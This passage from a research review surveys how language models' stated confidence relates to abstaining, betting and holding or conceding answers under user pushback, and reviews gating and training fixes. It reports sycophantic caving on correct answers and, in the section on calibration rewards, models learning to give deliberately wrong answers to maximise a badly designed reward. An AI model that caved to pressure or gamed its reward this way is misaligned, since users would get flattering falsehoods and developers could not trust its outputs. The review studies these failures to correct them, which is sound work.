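Kumaran and colleagues mostly compare questions under one set of instructions, while RiskEval compares penalties, so their results are compatible. Models can use confidence to choose which questions to skip without using the penalty to choose how many. For example, if a model always abstained on the 5% of questions where it was least confident, whatever the penalty, its confidence would predict its abstentions perfectly, as Kumaran and colleagues might expect, but it would fail RiskEval.

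A penalty of 9 and an instruction to answer only above 90% confidence call for the same behaviour, but models responded to the percentages and largely ignored the penalties. They may have trouble turning a penalty into a confidence cut-off, or may not attempt it. These studies used different questions and mostly different models, so a direct test would give one model the same questions under both instructions.

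Wang and colleagues claim more than their data show when they describe confidence and behaviour as decoupled. The models they tested abstained so rarely that RiskEval reveals little about which questions a model prefers to skip. Kumaran's finding doesn't fully explain the RiskEval results. If stated confidence mainly reflects readiness to answer, Gemini 3 Flash's 89% confidence makes sense, but GPT-5-nano answered despite reporting 51% on average.

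For objections, the safest course is to calculate the threshold outside the model from the costs of each error, and either compare it with a tested confidence estimate or give it to the model as a percentage. Even RiskEval made the task easier than it would be in conversation, where the assistant usually has to estimate the costs as well as act on them. (Fine-tuning can also strengthen the link between confidence and action.)

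### Bets, searches and disagreement

The same gap appears in other kinds of action. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for the probabilities of future events and then had them bet on those events at market odds. The market price acts as a threshold, so a model that gives an event an 80% probability should bet on it at a price of 70% and against it at 90%.

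No model chose the correct side more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side in most of their bets. Most of the models had bet correctly on a fair coin, so they could do the task when the probability was obvious. Even if seeing a market price of 70% reasonably led a model to lower its estimate from 80% part of the way toward that price, it should still have bet on the event.

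Pal and colleagues also offered the models a search tool, described as reliably correct, to use only when unsure. Models generally searched more when their confidence was low, but the relationship was moderate at best for most and close to zero for some. An assistant that follows this pattern would sometimes object to a claim on a weak suspicion that it could have checked.

In their remaining experiment, a user said each of the model's answers was wrong, and the researchers recorded whether the model kept it. This is their closest test of objecting, because keeping an answer meant disagreeing with the user. Models kept confident answers somewhat more often than doubtful ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did this most consistently, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash did no better than much smaller open models.

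Across the three experiments, models' calibration correlated only weakly with their consistency (0.17 on average), while their accuracy on the task correlated more strongly with it (0.51). Both figures are imprecise because they come from only seven models, but developers shouldn't take a low ECE as evidence that a model will act on its confidence.

### Changed answers with unchanged confidence

A model's behaviour can also change greatly while its stated confidence barely moves. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), fabricated evidence made models 48 percentage points more willing to commit to an answer on questions whose answers they could not have known. Their stated probabilities moved only about 3 points further from 50%, so monitoring those probabilities alone would have shown almost no change.

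In *Geometric Parrots*, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) found something similar when models faced disagreement. They showed ten models images of geometric and physical puzzles and asked for an answer, a justification and a confidence from 0 to 1. Each model then saw three replies, supposedly from other models, that all gave the same answer, different from its own. This answer was correct whenever the model had been wrong, and incorrect otherwise.

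GPT-5.6 Luna abandoned 66% of its correct answers, compared with 5% when the researchers only asked for a final answer, but its average confidence rose slightly, from 0.917 to 0.951. Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned 48% of its correct answers, and its average confidence went from 0.677 to 0.671. In every version of the experiment, including one with real replies from other models, average confidence changed by no more than 0.079 for any of the ten models.

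These averages cover every puzzle, including those where the model kept its answer or where the replies corrected a mistake. Confidence could have fallen on the abandoned correct answers and risen on the corrected ones, leaving the average unchanged. In one case Jawaid and colleagues describe, though, a model gave up a correct answer and reported 0.99 confidence both before and after. Another model that kept its answer reported the same confidence both times. The model that switched justified its new answer by describing three holes that weren't in the picture.

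The second confidence score refers to the new answer, so an unchanged score can mean that the model is now as confident in a wrong answer as it was in the right one. A user who sees only the final reply can't tell that the model changed its answer. A developer can record both answers and compare their P(True) ratings. This measure held up best under pressure in Tran's small open model, but the developer would first need to confirm that it works as well in larger ones.

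## Using confidence to decide when to hold or concede an answer

When a user disputes an assistant's answer, the assistant can hold (keep the answer) or concede (give it up). Holding is an objection, because the assistant is telling the user that their correction is or may be wrong. The objection rule therefore applies, and the assistant should hold if the probability that the correction is wrong exceeds the threshold. A developer can implement this as a confidence gate, a step that compares a confidence score with a threshold to choose the reply.

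Suppose the traveller to Bali asks how long her passport must stay valid. A gate would work like this:

1. The assistant answers before it has heard her opinion. It tells her six months.
2. The gate scores the assistant's confidence in that answer and stores the score. Suppose it is 85%.
3. She replies that she is fairly sure four months is enough, and the assistant looks for new evidence in her reply. It finds only her opinion. If travellers are right about such rules 80% of the time, Bayes' rule lowers the 85% to 59%.
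4. The gate compares 59% with the threshold. The assistant holds if the figure is above the threshold and concedes if it is below. If her reply had included something checkable, such as a link to an immigration page, the assistant would have reconsidered first by reading the page.

Because she could lose the holiday over a mistake, the threshold is low and the assistant should hold its answer. If the dispute were about a temple's founding date, with a threshold of 80%, the assistant should drop the matter, but it shouldn't tell her that she is right, because it thinks she is probably wrong.

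The gate stores the score before the challenge because, as Jawaid and colleagues found, confidence reported afterwards can look much the same even when the model has given up a correct answer.

### How models behave without a gate

Models already concede more readily when they are unsure. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* measures this with a test called MUSE, which the researchers ran on GPT-5.4 and six open models. They asked each model ten-option questions in medicine, economics and business, 100 times each (50 for GPT-5.4). They then calculated the sampling entropy of the answers, which is zero when the model gives the same answer every time.

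The researchers then asked each question again with only four options, the right one and three wrong ones chosen at random. After the model answered, they offered another wrong option and asked it to choose between that and its own answer. The table shows how often models switched.

| Questions | Seven-model average, zero entropy | Seven-model average, entropy above zero | GPT-5.4, zero entropy | GPT-5.4, entropy above zero |
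|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 13.9% | 29.9% |

The link between uncertainty and switching varies a lot. On economics questions, GPT-5.4 was four times as likely to switch when it was unsure, but on diagnosis questions its uncertainty made almost no difference. Llama 3.3 70B raised the economics average by switching on 77.2% of its uncertain questions, but it had only about 35 of them.

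The researchers call switching at zero entropy "pure sycophancy", on the grounds that the model was certain and gave in anyway. But a model can give the same wrong answer every time, and a user who disputes that answer may well be right. In MUSE the suggested option was always wrong, although the models had no information indicating this. Switching therefore never helped, and the test can't show whether an unsure model concedes too often or too rarely.

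The design also makes some of this switching hard to interpret. Suppose a model always picks the same wrong option when it sees all ten. There is a one-in-nine chance that the researchers later suggested that option, in which case the model would be switching back to its own preferred answer. There is a five-in-nine chance that the option never reappeared, so the model's certainty about it is weak evidence about the four-option choice. The researchers also used a neutral prompt, asking the model to consider an alternative without saying that anyone believed it, so a switch was not clearly agreement with a user.

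Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested whether models respond to advice as Bayes' rule prescribes. They mainly used Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, and asked it two-option questions about the latitude of cities. After the model answered, they told it what another model had supposedly said and how accurate that adviser was. They either left its own first answer visible or replaced it with "xx".

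Seeing its own answer made the model less likely to change it. The model changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. With no advice, a visible answer left the model's confidence 21 points too high on average.

Contradiction had the opposite effect. With the answer hidden, opposing advice moved the model's confidence 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, while supporting advice moved it only about 1.1 times as far. The model tended to switch answers when its confidence was below a threshold and hold when it was above. The table shows that threshold and what it should have been if the model's confidence was accurate.

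| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence at which the model was equally likely to switch or hold | Confidence above which Bayes' rule favours holding |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 50% |
| 60% | 92% | 60% |
| 70% | 96% | 70% |

An adviser who is right half the time on two-option questions provides no information, yet when this adviser disagreed, the model usually changed its answer unless it was at least 77% confident. The model already behaved somewhat as if it used a confidence threshold to decide when to hold its answer, but the threshold was too high.

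The two biases partly cancelled out. After opposing advice, the model's confidence in its first answer was 30 points too low on average when that answer was hidden, but 9 points too high when it was visible. Correcting only the stubbornness could therefore make the model give in more. GPT-4o showed both biases too. The adviser in these tests was a fictitious model, and advice from people may affect a model differently.

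### Recording confidence before the challenge

Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, tested a gate that includes all four steps. It is designed for agents, which are models that carry out longer tasks such as writing code or reports. Before the agent reads the user's reply, it privately lists the main claims that its work depends on, with a probability and any supporting evidence for each. The agent then handles the reply according to these rules:

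| Recorded confidence in the disputed claim | Vague complaint | Specific complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | Keep the work and ask what failed | Check the reported fault and revise only if it is real |
| Below 50% | Ask a question before changing anything, if several doubtful claims could be at fault | Fix that claim and leave the rest alone |

The 50% threshold treats spoiling correct work and leaving an error in place as equally harmful.

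Bui tested whether the timing of the record matters by giving five Gemini models 20 finished reports and calculations, 15 correct and five flawed. Bui then sent the models mistaken criticism of the correct ones and valid corrections of the flawed ones.

| Method | Correct drafts spoiled | Flawed drafts fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 41 of 75 (54.7%) | 24 of 25 |
| Record written after the complaint | 34 of 75 (45.3%) | 24 of 25 |
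| Record written before the complaint | 9 of 75 (12.0%) | 23 of 25 |

The same record and rules helped little when the agent wrote the record after reading the complaint. Writing it before reading the complaint prevented most of the damage. It also left one more flawed draft unfixed, but that difference could easily be chance. If the difference is real and valid complaints are as common as mistaken ones, writing the record early still does less harm overall unless an unfixed error is more than about eleven times as bad as a spoiled draft.

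In code review, when a user complained without naming a failing case, ordinary agents lost about as much confidence in correct code as in faulty code, and they reversed their judgment on 12.2% of the requirements that the code met. Agents with the record did so on one of 6,130. But the rules require an agent to keep confident claims when a complaint is vague, so an agent that never changed its mind would have done just as well.

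A better test used questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with mistaken hints about 238 right answers and valid hints about 238 wrong ones. For each model, Bui averaged the share of mistaken hints it resisted and the share of valid hints it accepted. The record raised this average by 5.7 to 7.4 points in the four models with published results. Prompts telling the models to be stubborn could make them resist as many mistaken hints as the record did, but only by making them reject more valid ones too.

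The gate depends on reliable initial confidence. On financial calculations, smaller models often began with a wrong figure, and holding on to it lowered their accuracy. Bui also tested a rule that kept every claim with at least 75% confidence, whatever the user said, and it stopped agents from fixing real bugs. Confidence in the disputed requirement was much more accurate than confidence in the whole piece of code, which is wrong if it misses a single case. An assistant should therefore score its confidence in the disputed claim, not in its whole reply.

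Bui tested only Gemini models with simulated users and chose the thresholds by hand. In long coding sessions, agents sometimes copied a user's mistaken complaint into a later record as fact. The stored score then already includes the user's opinion, so if the user repeats the complaint, it counts twice.

### Putting confidence back into the conversation

A simpler approach is to give the model its earlier confidence scores and let it decide whether to hold or concede. *Firm or Fickle?* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025) does this with Confidence-Aware Response Generation (CARG), which calculates confidence from the token probabilities of each answer and writes the score into the conversation history next to that answer. When the user objects, the model's input includes its earlier answers and their scores, but CARG does not compare the scores with a threshold.

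Li and colleagues challenged models eight times per question, with messages ranging from "Are you sure?" to insults and false claims of expertise. Average accuracy over the eight rounds was 74.8% with CARG and 71.3% for GPT-4o without it. Their consistency tests focus on answers that were right at first, so they show little about whether CARG helps a model accept a valid correction.

The benefit disappeared in newer models that reason at length before answering. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine of them with the same eight challenges and found no improvement from CARG. The models' confidence averaged 93.5%, varied little, and distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.57. On GPT-5.1, average accuracy was 98.9% with random scores between 50% and 100%, 98.3% with the real scores, and 98.5% with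 no scores.

These differences are too small to need an explanation, though Li, Krishnan and Padman suggest that random scores work as a kind of regularisation. GPT-5.1 was already keeping nearly all its right answers, so there was little to improve. The low AUROC matters more. Once a model has reasoned its way to an answer, it will write that answer with high probability whether or not the reasoning was sound.

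In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to correct the confidence score itself. They measure expected calibration error (ECE) separately at each turn of a conversation. On trivia questions, the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B's token probabilities rose from 6% to 26% after one persuasive message. Across three sets of questions, in 23.7% of the conversations where the model's confidence rose, it had just replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

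MTCal, the paper's remedy, is a small network that takes the model's hidden states as input. For each turn, it learns to predict the share of right answers among those with similar confidence. This cut the ECE after persuasion to 2% on the trivia questions. But the Brier score over all turns improved only from 0.222 to 0.200, and a constant guess of 50% would score 0.25. MTCal's estimates were therefore accurate on average but probably still poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, which a gate has to do.

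Zhang and colleagues then used MTCal to influence the reply directly, in a method called ConfChat. Each time the model chooses its next token, ConfChat scores the leading candidates:

$$s = \lambda\,\hat p + (1-\lambda)\,c$$

Here $\hat p$ is the probability the model assigns to the token, $c$ is MTCal's confidence if the reply continues with that token, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. After a challenge, ConfChat also adds the token's score from the first turn, which favors tokens that scored well both before and after the challenge. ConfChat has no explicit step for deciding whether to hold or concede, but the first answer always keeps some influence.

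ConfChat kept Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fairly stable over several rounds of persuasion. It did better than CARG, which did better than a prompt reminding the model to be careful about user feedback. However, the user messages were all attempts at persuasion, and a method that favours the first answer will naturally do well against those. ConfChat also needs access to the model's internals and runs extra calculations for every token.

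### When reconsidering improves accuracy

Conceding can also correct mistakes. The cave rate is the share of right answers that a model abandons after a challenge, and the correction rate is the share of wrong answers that it corrects. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both in four small open models. Each model answered a four-option question, and Lee replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could then write a reply of limited length before giving its final answer.

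| Model and questions | Maximum reply, in tokens | Cave rate | Correction rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, exam questions | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, exam questions | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, exam questions | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, exam questions | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B, school science | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 points |
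| Qwen3-4B, school science | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 points |
| OLMo-2 7B, school science | 1,024 | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 points |

When replies were limited to 96 tokens, or roughly 70 words, the challenge looked useless or harmful. With up to 1,024 tokens, the Qwen models corrected more than 40% of their mistakes, while their cave rates changed much less. A test that forces short replies can therefore make a model look sycophantic when the challenge would have improved its accuracy with a longer limit.

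This seems to conflict with Tran's finding that a bare objection changed far more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The difference may come from the questions. Tran asked for short answers to trivia, where a model either remembers the fact or doesn't, while on many exam questions it helps to work through the problem again.

Lee also gives a rule for when a challenge helps overall. If a is the share of first answers that are right, c the correction rate and k the cave rate, the change in accuracy is:

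$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

The challenge raises accuracy only if a is below the break-even point:

$$a^* = \frac{c}{c+k}$$

For OLMo-2 on the science questions, the break-even point a* is 36.8/(36.8 + 12.8), or 74.2%. The model initially got 76.6% right, which is above a*, so the challenge should lower its accuracy. It corrected 36.8% of the 23.4% it had wrong, a gain of 8.6 points, and abandoned 12.8% of the 76.6% it had right, a loss of 9.8 points. The net loss of 1.2 points could be due to chance. Qwen3-4B started at 85.9% on the same questions, below its break-even point of 93.2%, so its accuracy rose.

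The formula is arithmetic, so it always fits the data used to calculate the rates. It becomes useful when a developer measures c and k on one set of conversations and uses them to set policy for others. Tang and Lin's condition for when changing answers helps is the same inequality, rearranged.

Lee challenged every answer, but real users probably dispute wrong answers more often than right ones, so *a* should be the accuracy of the disputed answers. If users disputed OLMo-2's wrong answers twice as often as its right ones, 62% of the disputed answers would have been right. With the same cave and correction rates, reconsidering would raise accuracy on those answers by about 6 percentage points.

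The rule also treats losing a right answer and failing to correct a wrong one as equally bad. If losing a right answer is w times as bad as failing to correct a wrong one, the break-even point becomes c/(c + wk). With w = 4, Qwen3-4B's break-even point on the science questions falls from 93.2% to 77.5%, and challenging every answer would do more harm than good.

A confidence gate can apply the rule separately at each level of confidence. Suppose a model is right on 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence, and after a challenge it would abandon 10% of the right ones and correct 40% of the wrong ones. Reconsidering breaks even at 80% accuracy, so the model should hold those answers when a challenge contains no evidence. Models don't reliably do this on their own. Even when allowed to reason, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers in which it had been at least 90% confident.

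Lee also tried to prevent caving by steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's hidden states. The numbers came from the average difference in hidden states between cases where the model held a right answer and cases where it caved. In Qwen3-4B, steering cut the cave rate from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut the correction rate from 13.8% to 1.5% and left accuracy unchanged. It made the model less willing to change any answer, without helping it tell which answers were wrong.

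A gate could in principle solve this by steering the model to keep its first answer only when that answer is probably right. Lee tested several such gates, some of which also steered the model towards changing its answer in the other cases. The gates predicted whether the first answer was right with an AUROC of up to 0.81, but they raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points in Qwen3-4B and 1.0 in Qwen3-8B. A gate that used the answer key raised it by 6.9 and 1.5 points, respectively.

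Lee concludes that the gates were not accurate enough. That is convincing for Qwen3-4B, where the best gate achieved about 6% of the possible gain. A gate with an AUROC of 0.81 still ranks a wrong answer above a right one in about a fifth of comparisons. In Qwen3-8B, the best gate achieved two-thirds of the possible gain, but steering had little effect on that model. Both results come from the best of many combinations of gate and threshold, so a developer who had to choose one in advance would probably do worse.

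In the steering tests, the models had to answer without reasoning, and they correct few mistakes that way, so the results may not apply to an assistant that can reason through the question again. All of Lee's models had at most 8 billion parameters and ran in compressed form, and the challenge never included a reason. A larger model that receives an argument might behave quite differently.

### Responding to pressure instead of confidence

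Shah (2026), in *The Silicon Mirror*, describes a gate that reacts to how the user argues. It never estimates whether the assistant's answer is right. A program searches the user's messages for patterns that suggest pressure and calculates a risk score:

$$R = \min\bigl(1,\ (0.3\,\alpha + 0.2\,(1-\sigma) + 0.3\,\gamma)\,M + B\bigr)$$

α is how much the user seems to expect agreement, σ is how sceptical the user seems, and γ is how firmly the user holds a mistaken belief, each from 0 to 1. M depends on the persuasion tactic, such as pleading or citing fake research, and B adds as much as 0.15 in longer conversations. When the result exceeds 0.7, the assistant gets a prompt that puts accuracy ahead of agreeableness and loses access to some of its background material, which Shah considers easier to twist into agreement. Above 0.9, the restrictions are tighter. The model reviews the draft in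 a second call and can require up to two rewrites.

Shah tested the system on 437 conversations in which a user asserts a common misconception and keeps pressing it. The sycophancy rate fell from 9.6% to 1.4% in Claude Sonnet 4 and from 46.0% to 14.2% in Gemini 2.5 Flash. With just a plain instruction to be truthful, the rate was 2.1% in Claude, only three conversations more than with the full system, and 8.5% in Gemini, lower than with the full system. Gemini's risk scores stayed around 0.36, so the system never used its stricter prompts, and the pressure gate can't have caused Gemini's improvement.

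The user was wrong in every conversation, so the test could not detect objections to correct claims, which are the main danger of this design. The formula is supposed to measure confidence in a mistaken belief, but a program that matches word patterns can detect only the confidence. If M is 1, a nurse who is certain of a correct dose, expects agreement and shows no scepticism would score 0.8 before any adjustment for tactics, and the assistant would become more combative. A polite user who casually mentions a dangerous dose would score low and get the default treatment. Signs of pressure could still help a confidence gate recognise when a message is insistent but contains no evidence, and the gate's stored confidence should then hardly change.

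## Training models to tie disagreement to confidence

A confidence gate corrects the model's choices from outside, whereas training changes what the model does unaided. Researchers have trained different steps of the objection rule. Some train the model to report accurate confidence, and others train it to choose the right action given a probability and a set of penalties. Others train disagreement directly by rewarding the model for standing by some answers and conceding others.

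### Rewarding honest probabilities

RLVR gives a point for each right answer, whatever confidence the model states. A proper scoring rule adds a penalty that is lowest, on average, when the stated confidence equals the true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, $(q-a)^2$, where $q$ is the stated confidence and $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a true probability $\pi$ of being right, the expected penalty is:

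$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}\,(q-a)^2 &= \pi(1-q)^2 + (1-\pi)\,q^2 \\ &= (q-\pi)^2 + \pi(1-\pi)\end{aligned}$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, so the expected penalty is smallest when $q = \pi$. A model with a 70% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.21 if it states 70% and 0.30 if it states 100%. Other reasonable-looking penalties, such as the absolute difference between $q$ and $a$, don't have this property. With that penalty, the same model's expected penalty would be 0.42 if it stated 70% and 0.30 if it stated 100%.

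The Brier score has a weakness of its own when the model chooses the answer as well as the confidence. A model that gives an answer it knows to be wrong, and states 0% confidence, pays no penalty at all. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore keep the point for a correct answer and subtract the Brier score from it. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

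$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

When a model reports its confidence honestly, an answer with probability $\pi$ of being correct earns an expected reward of $\pi - \pi(1-\pi) = \pi^2$. An honest answer with a 70% chance of being right therefore earns 0.49 on average, while a deliberate mistake earns 0. The model does best by giving its most likely answer and stating how likely that answer is to be correct.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that each came with up to ten paragraphs of text. For some questions, they removed the paragraphs containing the answer. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other question sets, including trivia, maths and science.

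| Training | Similar questions: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model trained to rate the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The gain in AUROC is more valuable than the gain in expected calibration error (ECE), because rescaling the model's confidence scores could not have produced it. But an average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy on unfamiliar questions is far too large for an assistant working with a threshold of 5%. RLCR's prompt also tells the model to analyse its own uncertainty before giving a number. When Damani and colleagues gave that prompt to the model trained only for correctness, its ECE on similar questions fell only from 0.37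 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

RLCR scores a model's confidence in its own answer. To train the estimate that the objection rule needs, a developer could instead score the model's stated probability that a user's claim is wrong, using claims that someone has already checked. The Brier score should work here without the extra point that RLCR gives for a correct answer, because the user chooses the claim and the model can't reduce its penalty by picking something certain to be wrong.

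### Rewards that favour wrong answers

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 3B with a range of rewards and showed that deliberate mistakes are a practical problem. When the reward was the Brier score alone, or a similar logarithmic rule, the model's accuracy fell almost to zero on all four question sets.

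Adding a point for correctness helps only if it is large enough compared with the confidence penalty. If the developer doubles the Brier penalty, a model that is less than 50% sure of its best answer gets more reward by giving a wrong one on purpose. With the logarithmic penalty, the threshold is about 65%. On questions with missing paragraphs, the doubled Brier penalty reduced accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones, where giving up lost the least reward. It reduced accuracy to zero on one set of maths problems but did almost no harm on another, so a developer who tested the reward only on the second set would have missed the flaw.

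Some rewards that favour honest confidence penalise overstatement more than understatement. The Brier score penalises both equally, but Tan and colleagues also tested a reward of $q$ for a right answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the stated confidence. If the true probability is 80%, stating 90% loses about twice as much expected reward as stating 70%. They ranked eight rewards from most lenient towards overconfidence to most severe, and the trained models' average overconfidence fell in roughly that order, except for one model that often failed to follow the answer format. However, on the easy part of one maths set, the model trained with the most severe reward had an accuracy of 33%, compared with 53% for the model trained on correctness alone.

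Even for drug doses, it is safer to train with a symmetrical reward and use the objection threshold to account for the greater harm of a missed error. A reward that also led the assistant to overestimate the chance of an error when it is unsure would count that harm twice.

Tan and colleagues also point out that DCPO, which gives confidence its own reward, penalises the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target, so its confidence reward is not a proper scoring rule. For example, a model might solve a problem in five of eight attempts without being able to tell which ones succeeded. If DCPO's targets are 81% for a correct attempt and 31% for a wrong one, the model does best by stating 81% every time, although it is right only 62.5% of the time. DCPO still improved calibration considerably in practice.

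### Stating the confidence target

Another way to encourage honest uncertainty is to tell the model how confident it must be before it answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose this for the tests that developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses always scores at least as well as one that admits it is unsure. They would add an instruction to each question: answer only if you are more than $t$ confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses

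$$\frac{t}{1-t}$$

RiskEval uses the same scoring but states only the penalty. A target of 75% corresponds to a penalty of 3 points, though Kalai and colleagues give 2, apparently by mistake. They call a model "behaviorally calibrated" if it answers only when its chance of being right is above the target. An outsider can check this by comparing the model's right and wrong answers at different targets, without asking it for a probability.

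The same score can be adapted to objections. A correct objection would earn 1 point, silence would earn 0, and a false objection would lose $p^*/(1-p^*)$ points. For a drug dose, with a threshold of 5%, the penalty is only about 0.05 points, so the assistant should object on a slight suspicion. For the temple's founding date, with a threshold of 80%, the penalty is 4 points.

Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to base the target on real harms, because those depend on the problem, the application and the users. The targets in a test can instead be arbitrary or even random. That is reasonable for a test, since a model that follows any stated target will also follow one that a developer has worked out from real harms, though someone still has to work it out for each claim.

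This proposal and RLCR are closely related. Imagine scoring one answer at every target from 0 to 1, with the model answering whenever its stated confidence $q$ is above the target, and multiplying each score by $2(1-t)$. Adding up the scores gives

$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\int_0^q 2t\,dt = -q^2$$

for a right and a wrong answer, which is exactly RLCR's reward. Training a model to report honest confidence is therefore equivalent to training it for good decisions at every threshold at once, as long as a program applies the threshold to the report.

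### Training a model to follow the target

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) aims to make the model apply the threshold itself. Wu and colleagues had earlier put random confidence targets in the prompt and trained with the matching penalties, but the model made about as many errors whatever the target. He, He and colleagues found that the training algorithm was cancelling out the penalties.

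The algorithm, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose six of eight answers are right and two are wrong. With a target of 50%, the rewards are 1 and −1, and the adjusted rewards are 0.58 and −1.73. With a target of 90%, the rewards are 1 and −9, but the adjusted rewards are the same. The size of the penalty affects the adjusted rewards only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

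Their method, RLEC, drops the division. The penalties for very high targets then become so large that they dominate training, so RLEC gradually scales down all the rewards for high targets during training. This doesn't change which choice is best at any target, because it shrinks the rewards for every choice by the same proportion.

RLEC worked where the earlier attempt had failed. As the target accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions on which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model abstained rose from about 19% to about 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. This suggests that training can make models respond to stated penalties, which the models in RiskEval hardly did. However, 81% is well short of the 90% target. On a set of obscure factual questions, accuracy fell short of the target by 38 percentage points on average, almost as much as without RLEC.

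He and colleagues also compared RLEC with RLCR, using a program to withhold RLCR's answers when the stated confidence was below the target. On a score that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones according to the target, RLEC did better with a 30-billion-parameter model (0.261 against 0.236), and RLCR did better with a 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 against 0.214). RLCR gives the developer a number to inspect and recalibrate, but the RLCR model in this comparison stated its confidence only in steps of 10 percentage points. For dangerous claims, where the threshold might be 5%, a developer would need finer steps to separate a 2% suspicion from a 7% one.

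### Training the step from belief to action

In RLEC, the prompt gives the threshold as a percentage. Yamin and colleagues set a harder task, in which the model is given only the costs and has to calculate the threshold. They use the formula for objections, with "act" in place of objecting and "hold" in place of staying silent.

The study used 200 cases from 20 public datasets on subjects such as medicine, finance and equipment failure, each rewritten as a short description. In one, a 27-year-old student has passed none of nine courses. Unnecessary academic support would cost 100 and failing to prevent a dropout would cost 1,000, so a model should offer support if it estimates the chance of a dropout at more than 9.1%. Each case came with five pairs of costs and eight ways of presenting them, including insurance, bets and trades.

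The researchers first asked each model for the probability five times, without mentioning costs, and averaged the replies. In a new conversation, they gave it the same description and the costs, and asked for a probability and a decision. This separates two faults, which are changing the probability when only the costs have changed and choosing an action that doesn't follow from the probability just stated.

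All six models tested (Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 12 billion parameters) had both faults. When they answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted their own stated probability, and the larger models did little better. Their probabilities also moved by 16 to 24 percentage points once the costs appeared, after allowing for random variation between replies. Telling the models to reason step by step cut contradictory decisions to between 5% and 8% in the three best models, but it did not reliably stop their probabilities from shifting.

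Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on examples that paired the model's own earlier probability with the action it implied. The examples never included the true outcome, so this training teaches models to act consistently with their beliefs but doesn't make those beliefs more accurate. A model that gave the failing student a 3% chance of dropping out would learn to do nothing, which is consistent with its belief but probably a mistake.

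Fine-tuning for direct answers reduced both faults in every model. The improvement carried over well to new subjects, where the rate of contradictory decisions was within 3 percentage points of the rate on familiar subjects for five of the six models. It carried over less well to new kinds of payoff. When training left out a whole class of payoffs, such as both bets and trades, the models still made contradictory decisions 16% to 43% of the time on that class. Fine-tuning with step-by-step reasoning brought the rate below 2% for the three best models on familiar payoffs, but on unfamiliar classes it made three models worse than when they were only prompted to reason.

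The shift in probabilities had the opposite pattern. Fine-tuning for direct answers reduced it to between 2 and 12 points. New payoffs barely affected it, while new subjects doubled or tripled it. Both kinds of change are likely to cause difficulty in conversation, because users raise every kind of subject and rarely describe the stakes as a cost or a bet.

In half the cases of another test, the researchers replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as one about how long the intervention would take. When answering directly, the original models correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in 11% to 43% of cases. Fine-tuning raised this to 85% for the smallest Gemma model and at least 93% for the others. But the fine-tuned models misapplied the costs in 12% to 27% of cases where both were given.

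Splitting the work between two models solved most of this problem. One checks for missing costs and passes complete cases to the other, which was trained only to decide. For five of the six base models, the pair got 88% to 99% of cases entirely right. An assistant could use a similar check to detect when the stakes are unknown and it needs to ask about them or use an average cost.

### Training the disagreement itself

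The methods so far leave out the user. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Faithful Integrity Against Opposing Argument*, train a model to adjust how far it gives way to a user according to its confidence. Their method, AFICE, has four steps:

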